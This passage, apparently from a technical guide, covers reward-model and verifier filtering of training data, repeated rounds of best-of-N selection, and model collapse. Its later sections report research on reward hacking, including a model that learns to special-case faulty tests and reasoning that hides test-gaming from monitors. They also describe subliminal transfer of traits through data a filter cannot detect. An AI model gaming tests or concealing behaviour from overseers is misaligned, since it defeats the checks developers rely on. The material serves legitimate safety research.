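| Independent judge on a random sample of the selected data | bad completions that the filter accepts | dangerous advice rises from 1 in 10,000 responses to 1 in 100 | 0.036 |
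| Gap between score and judge | over-optimisation | right answers fall from 50% to 40% while the score rises | 0.020 |
| Length | drift towards longer or shorter text | the average rises from 200 to 220 words, with a standard deviation of 60 | 0.056 |
| Distinct n-grams (sequences of n words) | loss of variety | approaches that made up 5% of responses disappear | 0.051 |
| Pass rate by prompt difficulty | losses on hard prompts | the pass rate on the hardest tenth of prompts falls from 10% to 5% | 0.002 |
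| Held-out tasks | forgetting | the model loses an ability that the monitoring prompts don't use | 0 |

For the first check, a developer needs about 300 randomly chosen completions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 completions. The judge should not share the reward model's training data, because it may then have the same flaws. Careful human graders are a safer choice than a language model where the budget allows, as the study by Rao and colleagues suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests, which can reveal failures that a random sample would probably miss.

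Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score as a sign of how far selection exploits the reward model. Some gap is expected, because under the normal model the judged gain is only r times the gain in score. A fall in the ratio of judged gain to score gain is the warning sign. If the judged gain is 0.73 when the score has risen by 1.03, then at the same ratio it should be 1.66 when the score has risen by 2.34. A measured gain of only 0.65 would suggest that the extra selection has mostly found the reward model's errors.

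Measuring length and variety on every completion takes little compute. Longer responses contain more distinct n-grams, so the developer should compare equal amounts of text and count distinct n-grams separately for each prompt.

To measure pass rates by difficulty, the developer groups the prompts by how often the source policy passes them, then draws new completions from both models. Reusing the completions that defined the groups would be misleading, because some prompts land in the hardest group through bad luck, and their pass rate would appear to rise even if training had changed nothing.

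Some held-out tasks should test abilities far from the training data. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on correct arithmetic solutions from a larger model. Its arithmetic accuracy rose by 25.5 points, but its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero.

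## What happens when filtering and training are repeated?

When a developer repeats filtering and training, each round starts from better completions than the last. But if the reward model stays the same, every round also selects for the same errors, and small shifts in each round can add up to a large one.

### How selection compounds

The first round's winner ranks below u with probability u^N, as in the derivation of the KL formula. If training copies the selected distribution exactly, every draw in the second round comes from that distribution, so the second winner ranks below u with probability (u^N)^N, or u^(N²). After t such rounds the probability is u^(N^t), the same as for one round of best-of-N^t selection.

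The next table shows this for N = 8. The average score is in standard deviations of the original source policy's scores, and the KL divergence comes from the usual formula for best-of-N selection.

| Round | Equivalent single round | KL from the original (nats) | Average score | Draws per prompt so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 8 |
| 2 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 16 |
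| 3 | best of 512 | 5.24 | 3.04 | 24 |

Repetition seems efficient because 24 draws per prompt over three rounds have the same effect as 512 draws in one round. But a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will underestimate the total shift. Each comparison gives 1.20 nats, which adds up to 3.61, while the third model is 5.24 nats from the original. The monitoring log should therefore always include a comparison with the original policy.

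Over-optimisation compounds in the same way. In the earlier invented example, one completion in 200 exploited a flaw in the reward model. One, two, three and four rounds of best-of-4 selection are equivalent to a single round with N = 4, 16, 64 and 256, where the quality gains were 0.67, 1.00, 0.65 and −0.89. The model is therefore worse after the fourth round than it was at the start, even though each round keeps one completion in four.

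If a verifier always gives the same completion the same verdict, and training reproduces the filtered distribution exactly, every completion passes after one round. A second round then changes nothing, and the false positives stay. Further rounds with such a verifier can help only because real training reproduces that distribution imperfectly, and because learning on some prompts raises the success rate on others.

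### Why real rounds move less

RAFT took between 10 and 18 rounds to converge, depending on N. If the model learned to copy the selected completions exactly, 15 rounds at N = 8 would equal picking the best of about 35 trillion completions. The first round alone would raise the average reward to 2.91, the average for the starting model's best-of-8 completions. The actual final reward at temperature 0.85 was 2.180. The two figures may come from different prompts and sampling settings, so the size of the gap is approximate.

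Much of the gap probably arises because a round of RAFT trains on only one completion for each of 2,048 prompts, which is too few for the model to learn the selected distribution for any one prompt. The model can still learn what the selected completions have in common across prompts, such as tone, format and level of detail. Dong and colleagues found that at temperature 0.7 the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts, so some of what the model learned didn't carry over to new prompts.

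Biases probably compound at closer to the full rate than quality does, because they transfer more easily between topics. A good answer to a question about tax law teaches the model little about cooking, but a preference for long answers applies to both.

### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model can lose accuracy between rounds even if it makes no new kind of error, because the completions it compares become more alike. Under the normal model of selection, training on the best of 8 samples shrinks the spread of scores to 61% of the original. A pairwise accuracy of 75% then falls to about 67% after one round and 61% after three.

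Meta's helpfulness reward model was less accurate when the two responses were closer in quality. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which one response was significantly better, but on 54.7% of pairs that annotators called negligibly different.

The other cause is unfamiliar text. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on prompts and responses unlike those it had trained on. Its accuracy dropped in both cases, but more when the responses were unfamiliar. Repeated filtering usually makes this more harmful change, since it keeps the prompts and changes the responses. LeVine and colleagues also adapted a method from classification to detect unfamiliar inputs, which a developer could use to tell when a reward model needs new data.

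### How Meta refreshed its reward model

Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model (RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5). Annotators delivered new preference comparisons in batches, which Meta used to train successively better reward models. In each round, Meta generated several answers to each prompt with the most recent 70-billion-parameter model, selected the best answer using the best reward model available at the time, and trained on the selected answers. It also trained its smaller models on these answers. Meta used only this kind of filtered training until the fourth version, and afterwards followed it with PPO.

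Up to RLHF-V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the previous round. The models kept improving overall, but some abilities got worse. For instance, RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the top samples from all earlier rounds to the training data. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. The evidence for the regression came from reading outputs.

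The best sampling temperature changed too. For one of the later chat models, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 completions, above the usual range of 0.7 to 1.0. Training makes a model's output more uniform, so a temperature that gave useful variety in the first round may give near-duplicates in the third.

To check for over-optimisation, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and Meta suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. That is plausible, but Meta didn't run a comparison without updates.

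*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same basic loop still in use a year later. In each round, the latest chat model writes 10 to 30 answers per prompt and a reward model picks the best one. The answers usually come from the best checkpoint of the previous round, but Meta sometimes used the checkpoint that was strongest at a particular skill. This is a simple defence against the kind of regression seen in RLHF-V3. Few published accounts include this detail, so it's hard to know how far other laboratories follow the same procedure today.

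### When a filter prevents model collapse

Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse, a process known as model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a filter has to be to prevent it in a single round. Their theory uses a much simpler task than writing text. A generator sorts examples into two classes and gets a share e of them wrong. The verifier accepts right labels with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and a linear classifier then trains on an unlimited number of accepted labels. The classifier becomes perfect if

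e < 1 / (1 + f/t),

and above that point it learns the exact opposite of the truth.

The condition is equivalent to (1 − e) · t > e · f, which means that more than half of the accepted labels must be right (purity above 50%). With two classes and unlimited data, the model always learns the majority label. A language model can be wrong in many different ways, so its errors don't all favor the same wrong answer, and a lower purity may be enough.

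An experiment by Feng and colleagues supports this. They trained new models on up to 10 million answers from a small transformer that computed the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices and was right about 20% of the time. Without a filter, the new models did worse than the original transformer, and with a perfect filter their accuracy nearly doubled. They matched the original when the filter accepted roughly 54% of the wrong answers, even though only about a third of the accepted answers were right.

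A second experiment tested language models as filters for news summaries written by Llama 2. Training on the summaries to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original. Selection by Llama 3 was no better than random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. Feng and colleagues explain that a filter's usefulness depends on how its selections relate to the generator's particular errors.

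### Convergence to what the verifier knows

Yi, Liu and colleagues extended the theory to many rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). They study linear regression, in which training estimates a set of unknown numbers from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of these numbers, called its knowledge center, and accepts a data point only if the point is close enough to what that estimate predicts. Each round generates data from the current model, filters it and fits a new model to only the accepted points.

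At first the filter helps by removing noise. Over many rounds, though, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. A stricter filter speeds up the convergence but doesn't change what the model converges to.

In an invented example, a model estimates a single unknown number whose true value is 0. The verifier's estimate is 1, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's.

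| Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | falls to 0, then rises to 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | falls steadily and levels off at 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 | rises from 0.5 to 1 |

The same verifier can thus produce a reversal, a plateau or a steady decline, depending on where the model starts. Developers who filter a strong model's output with a weaker judge risk the result in the last row.

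The proof assumes that one true answer exists, that it lies within the range the verifier considers possible, and that the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit. It also relies on a convenient arrangement of the generated inputs. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model to converge to.

They tested the prediction on more complex models. An image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits went through 40 rounds of filtering and retraining, each using the 10% of generated images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score (FID, where lower is better) reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Most of the improvement therefore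 seems to come from the real data used to train the verifier.

In a test on news summaries, a small language model went through 15 rounds of filtering and training. It improved in the early rounds and then levelled off. The theory explains this plateau less well, because the filter compared each summary with a human-written one and so had little of the bias the theorem describes. The limit may have been a lack of variety to select from, since the model wrote only its single most likely summary of each article.

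### Repeated filtering as reinforcement learning

A graded score leads to a different end point. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a person picks one of N outputs with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. If N is very large and the new model fits the chosen outputs exactly, then, up to a constant, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r), and t rounds multiply it by exp(t · r).

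This is also the target distribution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. If one output scores a point higher than another, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 2.7 in one round and 148 in five. Each added round therefore weakens an implicit KL penalty, from β = 1 after the first round to 0.2 after the fifth.

The theory also predicts diminishing returns. In each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least

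((N − 1)/N) · variance of exp(r) / maximum of exp(r).

As the outputs converge on the highest reward, the variance approaches zero and so does this guaranteed gain. The result requires a fixed reward with an upper limit, and it applies only to the reward used for selection, not to true quality.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the images within ten rounds. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, was not meant to favor any class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward model that scores one style of answer slightly higher could narrow a text dataset in the same way.

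### Measured gains and plateaus

In experiments with language models, most of the gain comes in the first two or three rounds. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models with a method called ReST-EM. In each round, a model writes many solutions to each problem, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the original base model is trained on them. The resulting model writes the next round's solutions. The researchers used 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems for training.

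Several rounds of filtering and training improved the models more than one round did, and they outperformed models trained on human-written solutions. But the gains diminished after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since every round reuses the same small set of problems.

A model that judges its own completions reaches its limit even sooner. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the "generation-verification gap", which is the accuracy of the completions that pass the filter minus the accuracy of all completions. For a pass-or-fail filter, this is purity minus the source policy's success rate. They repeatedly trained four Qwen-1.5 models (7 to 72 billion parameters) on grade-school math solutions that the models themselves had judged correct.

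The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for all four sizes, so a larger model has no obvious advantage in how many rounds it can use. When the 7-billion-parameter model used a cruder self-check, labelling each answer only as correct or incorrect, the gap vanished after one round. A limit is expected because no outside information enters this loop.

Song and colleagues also found that some gains were misleading. After one round, the two smaller models scored higher than the filtered data they had trained on because they had learned to write answers in the format the benchmark required, which raised their scores without improving their mathematics. A developer who sees a large first-round gain should check how much of it remains under a more lenient answer parser.

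The number of samples in each round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) compares ways of dividing a sampling budget over rounds in mathematical reasoning. With the same number of samples in every round, performance first improved and then declined, even with a reward model filtering the data. Budgets that grew each round, in one case by doubling, gave smoother and mostly upward curves, though some also declined after very long training. The theory of Yi and colleagues partly explains the difference, because the noise in a round shrinks only as the number of accepted samples grows. However, that noise alone would produce a plateau, so the decline probably has another cause, such as overfitting or errors in the reward model.

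### What happens to variety

In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, the final distribution keeps only the highest-scoring outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the original model. How much variety remains depends on how many outputs share the top score. A pass-or-fail verifier gives every correct solution the same score, so in theory all approaches that produce correct solutions remain. If a reward model gives every completion a slightly different score, almost nothing remains in the end except the top-scoring completion, even if its lead is tiny.

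Small samples can reduce variety even when the filter treats all correct solutions alike. Suppose each round keeps 16 correct solutions to a prompt and the model copies their mix exactly. An approach that makes up 4% of correct solutions is missing from the 16 about half the time, and the model then stops producing it for good. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen solutions use different approaches shrinks by one sixteenth each round, and by almost half over ten rounds. Real models lose variety more slowly because they also learn approaches from other prompts. Keeping more solutions per round slows the loss, which is another reason for a growing budget.

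Experiments have produced conflicting results. Song and colleagues measured variety by coverage, which rose over successive rounds when the model had only a few attempts per problem but fell when it had many. They suggest that the model fails to recognise rare correct answers, so filtering removes them and the model settles on a wrong answer for some problems. Singh and colleagues, however, found that ReST-EM improved coverage.

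The filter may explain the difference. ReST-EM checked solutions against known answers or tests, so it accepted rare correct solutions as readily as common ones, while Song's models judged their own solutions. ReST-EM also restarted from the base model in every round. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which of these differences mattered most.

### Comparing the remedies

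Each remedy addresses a different problem, so a developer may need more than one.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New preference labels | stale reward model | variety already lost |
| Human or earlier data in the mix | lost variety and abilities | errors in the reward model |
| Restart from the base model | forgetting that builds up over rounds | bias carried over in the data |
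| More samples in later rounds | noise and chance loss of variety | biased filter |
| Stopping rule | late decline | the limit on quality itself |

Of these, only new preference labels give the reward model information about the latest completions, but they are also the most expensive. A small new batch is not enough to train a reward model on its own, so it is best combined with earlier batches, as Meta did. Labels also help only if the labelers' standards stay stable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which users' preferences change along with the model's output, and finds a risk that both drift together while variety collapses.

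Mixing in human or earlier data has the clearest guarantee. Suppose a share s of each round's data is filtered and the rest comes from a fixed reference, such as the original model. Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most N, but it acts only on the share s. If s · N is below 1, the multiplication can't run away, and Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence from the reference can be written as

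KL ≤ ln((1 − s) / (1 − s · N)).

At N = 8 with 5% filtered data, the divergence never exceeds 0.46 nats, no matter how many rounds follow. With 10% the limit is 1.50 nats, and at 12.5% there is no guaranteed limit. Most developers want to use far more than 12.5% filtered data.

Above this limit, reference data preserves some variety. If half the data is filtered at N = 8 and training copies the mix exactly, nearly all of the filtered half ends up at the highest scores, while the other half stays as varied as the reference. In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, one third of the data was filtered, and the reward rose while the ten classes stayed roughly equal. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model when someone deliberately chose bad samples.

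The choice of reference data also matters. Singh and colleagues left human-written solutions out of their rounds because these may not be the best ones to learn from. Meta used the top samples from earlier rounds, which avoid that drawback but reflect the errors of the older reward models that selected them. Scoring the samples again with the current reward model would catch some of these errors.

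Restarting from the base model in each round takes almost no extra compute, because the developer has to train in every round anyway. Singh and colleagues found that restarting performed about as well on the training task as continuing from the previous model, and much better on other tasks. Restarting can't undo the compounded effects of selection, because the latest model still generates the data.

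A stopping rule works only if its measurements are independent of the filter. RAFT stopped when the reward had stayed about the same for three rounds, but that reward came from the model that selected the data. ReST-EM stopped each round's training when the reward on separate validation problems no longer improved. This rule is safer when the checker is reliable, because the reward then measures correctness.

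For tasks without a checker, the developer can have an independent judge compare each round's model with the previous one, and repeat the blind test of selected against random completions. When the judge no longer prefers the selected completions, another round with the same filter provides no useful training signal. The sample must be large enough to detect the expected gain. At an accuracy near 50%, detecting a gain of two points takes about 5,000 independent answers from each model, since the standard error of the difference is then one point. Because later rounds tend to bring small gains, every round's model is worth saving so that the developer can go back if a decline becomes clear only a round or two later.

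## Does passing an accurate filter make data good to train on?

Training data can be mediocre even if the verifier that filtered it judges every final answer correctly. The training loss covers every token of a kept completion, including long stretches of reasoning that the verifier never checked. Filtering also removes completions, and sometimes whole prompts, that the model could have learned from.

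### Filtered and unfiltered answers compared

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a dataset of worked reasoning. To test answer filters, they had DeepSeek-R1, a strong open reasoning model, write 63,200 answers. They applied each filter separately and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the remaining answers. One baseline kept a random half of the answers and another kept them all. The table gives average scores for the mathematics data, with standard errors.

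| Filter | Mathematics benchmarks | All eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (twice the data) | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 41.9 ± 0.4 |
| Random half | 64.8 ± 0.9 | 41.6 ± 0.4 |
| Drop answers with long paragraphs | 64.5 ± 0.9 | 38.0 ± 0.4 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 41.1 ± 0.4 |
| Drop non-English answers | 63.1 ± 1.0 | 41.1 ± 0.5 |
| Keep answers that a GPT model verifies | 61.4 ± 1.1 | 40.0 ± 0.5 |

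No filter beat the random half. The GPT model was the only filter that selected for correctness, and training on its selection scored 3.4 points lower in mathematics than training on the random half, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. The GPT model may have rejected correct answers that it couldn't follow, so the result is weak evidence about accurate filters. For code and science, training on all the answers did about as well as using the best filter. Guha and colleagues therefore left answer filtering out of their final recipe, which produced 1.2 million examples.

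Unit tests are a more objective check. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) ran them on 445,618 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to competitive programming problems, and 34% passed. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model separately on all the solutions, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed.

| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
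| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Passing solutions | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failing solutions | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

The model trained on failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on passing solutions. The gap on CodeContests was only 0.2 points, so these results are not enough to conclude that errors help. But keeping only correct solutions did not improve scores on either benchmark.

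### Why removing wrong answers can cost more than it gains

Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder questions. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the questions are easy, with a pass rate of 64%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 4%. If every question gets the same number of samples, 34% of the solutions pass, as in the experiment. Easy questions then supply 94% of the passing solutions but only 27% of the failing ones. Comparing the two sets therefore also compares easy questions with hard ones. A cleaner test would compare passing and failing solutions to the same questions.

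Dataset size can't explain why the failing solutions did better, because both sets were the same size. It may explain part of the unfiltered set's lead, since that set was three times as large. But in the mathematics experiment by Guha and colleagues, doubling the data added only 0.8 points, which is within the noise.

Wrong answers may also contain useful reasoning. A program can fail its tests because of one bad line even when the analysis behind it is sound, and a weaker model can still learn from that analysis. When Guha and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher, the trained model's average mathematics score rose from 64.8 to 71.6, even though QwQ-32B scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several benchmarks, so a source policy's value as a teacher depends on more than how often it is right. Zhu and Kang found that training only on incorrect answers did clear harm, but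 they used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which contained no reasoning from a stronger model.

The loss of hard prompts is the best supported of these explanations. When Guha and colleagues filtered questions instead of answers, the best method beat random selection by an average of 4% for mathematics and 6% for code. For code, that method was to keep the questions a language model rated hardest. Tong and colleagues' gains from giving hard problems more solutions also support this explanation.

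But selecting for difficulty doesn't always help. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason about images and text, reports that filtering by difficulty or by length lowered performance. Its developers blamed a loss of variety and kept all 583,000 examples. Guha and colleagues avoided part of this problem because they selected from a much larger pool and kept the dataset size fixed.

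### Where filtering clearly helps

Filtering matters most when a model trains on its own completions. If the completions y come from the model π itself at temperature 1, the average gradient of the loss at the start of training is

−Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = −∇ Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Unfiltered completions therefore give the model no consistent direction in which to move, and any improvement in quality has to come from selection. Completions from a stronger source policy already pull the trained model towards better answers without a filter. Both DeepSeek-R1 experiments were of this kind, so they say little about a method such as RAFT.

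Errors also do more harm when a completion contains only an answer. In Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment, a new model improved when trained on filtered data but got worse without filtering, probably because the wrong answers included no reasoning it could learn from.

A filter can also select for more than correctness. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes 1.2 million mathematics solutions from a source policy that could run code. The developers kept only solutions with a correct final answer in which the code did substantial new work, such as a search too long to do by hand. They also dropped solutions with more than two code blocks, which they say helped in preliminary experiments. Only 15,000 examples remained. The combined rules may well have helped, but a remark about preliminary experiments is weak evidence.

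### Threshold filtering and reward weighting

A reward threshold gives every kept completion the same weight in training. Reward weighting keeps all the completions and multiplies each one's loss by exp(β · r), where r is the completion's reward and β sets how strongly the reward affects its weight.

*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning and then generates an image. BAGEL produced 357,300 samples for about 3,500 prompts of the kinds it often failed on. A second model judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the sample's score. A threshold of 0.5 kept 57.1% of the samples.

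| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | WISE | OneIG-Bench, text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 |
| All samples, equal weight | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 |
| Samples above the threshold | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| All samples, reward-weighted | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 |

Reward weighting beat threshold filtering on every reported benchmark and metric, although the gaps on DPG-Bench and WISE are small. Threshold filtering didn't beat the original model on any of the four measures in the table. Both methods made the images for a given prompt less varied, lowering the diversity score from 0.209 to 0.134 with filtering and 0.141 with weighting.

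Part of the advantage of weighting may come from stricter selection. A threshold that keeps 57.1% of the samples shifts the data by only 0.56 nats, less than best-of-4 selection does. Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues set β to 5. With rewards between 0 and 1, a sample with a reward of 1.0 would count about 12 times as much as one that just passed the threshold, though they normalised the rewards first, so the actual ratio may differ. Comparing weighting with a higher threshold, or with keeping the best few samples for each prompt, would show how much of the gain comes from weighting itself. Stronger weighting also makes the result depend more on the scorer's highest rewards, which is where over-optimisation begins.

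### Honest solutions that led to test-gaming

Even a filter that makes no mistakes about final answers can produce data that teaches bad behaviour. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each coding problem had several test cases, one of them wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write special code for the wrong case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

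The researchers first generated solutions with a system prompt that encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. They then selected honest solutions from ten attempts per problem, used a language-model judge to remove any remaining hacks, and checked the set by hand, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. The final set had 146 examples.

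The researchers trained the model on these solutions with and without the original system prompt. The hack rate on new problems fell when they kept the prompt, but rose significantly above the untrained model's when they removed it. The completions were the same in both cases, so the prompt must account for the difference.

The likely explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning as well as the code. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Because this attention to the tests was a response to the original prompt's instructions, training without that prompt teaches the model to think about the tests unprompted, which sometimes leads it to hack on new problems.

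Training other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples partly supported this explanation. Training without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers concluded that the readable content of the reasoning must be at least partly responsible, because a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini would probably not have affected the other models.

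The experiment is small and covers one kind of task, though a multiple-choice version gave the same result. It also didn't include a run on the code alone, without the reasoning, which one of the researchers agreed would be valuable. The researchers think this effect is almost certainly not why frontier models hack tests today. But any developer who adds instructions to get better completions, and removes them before training, creates the same mismatch.

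### Traits in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a new model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original design and repeats part of it. A system prompt gives the source policy a trait, such as a love of owls, and the source policy then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes malformed sequences and any reference to the trait. A student model starts from the same base model and trains on the remaining sequences. A control student trains on sequences that the base model wrote without that system prompt.

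Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect with 10,000 sequences per trait, and it was sometimes very strong. One student trained on numbers from a source policy meant to express love for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker when the data was chess moves, and almost absent in one of the three models, Ministral-8B. One model's preference for elephants, dogs and tigers even fell.

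A content filter would have very little to detect in such data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate sequences with the trait from control sequences. It reached an AUC of 0.53, meaning it ranked a random trait sequence above a random control sequence 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A more sophisticated classifier might do better.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found important limits. LoRA is a cheap training method that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds the product of two small matrices:

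W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A,

where r, the rank, limits how complex the change can be, and α scales it. The next table shows how often one student named the wolf as its favourite animal. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, the rate was 50.4% with the same system prompt as in training but 12.9% with an empty one. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way for traits to spread. That seems right for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight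 of its new training tasks, so it isn't confined to numbers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the special prompt pushes the source policy's internal state in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar push by imitating the output. In support of this, a trait transferred poorly if adding its direction to the model's internal state didn't produce the trait. Transfer failed both from Qwen to OLMo and from OLMo to Qwen, which are unrelated model families. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up related traits, so the trait that reaches the student may differ from the original.

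Reward-filtered data often meets the condition for subliminal learning that the source policy and the trained model share a base model. If the two are identical and receive the same prompt, there is no new trait to pass on. The risk arises when the source policy has a special prompt or extra training. For example, a developer may restart from the base model in every round to leave behind the latest model's quirks, but the completions could carry some of them over. The experiments on subliminal learning didn't use best-of-N selection or repeated rounds, so the size of this risk is unknown.

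A scorer may also pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented words. They scored the lists with a judge that preferred one animal, then used GRPO to train the models on those scores. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, text type and animals, the trained model's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different preferences.

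The effects were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Judges from another model family produced no detectable transfer. Best-of-N selection also depends on how a scorer ranks completions to the same prompt, so it could have a similar effect, but these experiments don't test that.

### Checking the answer and checking the text

Outcome scoring uses only the result of a completion, such as the final number or the test results. Process scoring also assesses the steps that led to it. The difference can affect a large share of the data, as Rao and colleagues found when mathematicians graded strictly.

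Process scoring has its clearest measured advantage in reinforcement learning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model explains which features determine a decision, and an exact checker can score the explanation. Training on that score for 150 steps raised the result on new cases from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. When training rewarded only the outcome, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the result ended at 0.714.

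A partial process check can fail too. When the checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to cite extra ones. One explanation listed eight features where three were enough. A filter with the same flaw would also favour padded explanations.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even with a record of the prompts, completions, verifier labels and gradients from training, you can't tell which accepted completions are correct, because different assignments of correctness fit the same record. A second check therefore needs information from outside that record, such as a human grader's assessment or a reliable process score.

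Inspecting the reasoning would probably have helped in the test-gaming experiment, because half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that didn't mention the tests. If a developer had five honest solutions to a problem, and the reasoning for each had an independent 50% chance of mentioning the tests, there would be a 97% chance that at least one didn't mention them, and the developer could keep that one. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

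Over many rounds, selecting completions by their reasoning could favour those that game the tests without mentioning them, which would make the reasoning less useful as a warning. It is safer to keep at least one reasoning check out of the selection and use it only for monitoring.

Reading the text can't reveal a trait hidden in random numbers, so finding one requires testing the trained model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer of such traits without harming task performance. A simpler option is to copy the control from the original experiments. The developer trains a second student on completions from the base model without the special prompt or extra training, then asks both students the same questions on unrelated subjects. If a trait appears in 10% of the control's answers and 15% of the other student's, about 700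 answers from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison can find only traits that the questions bring out.
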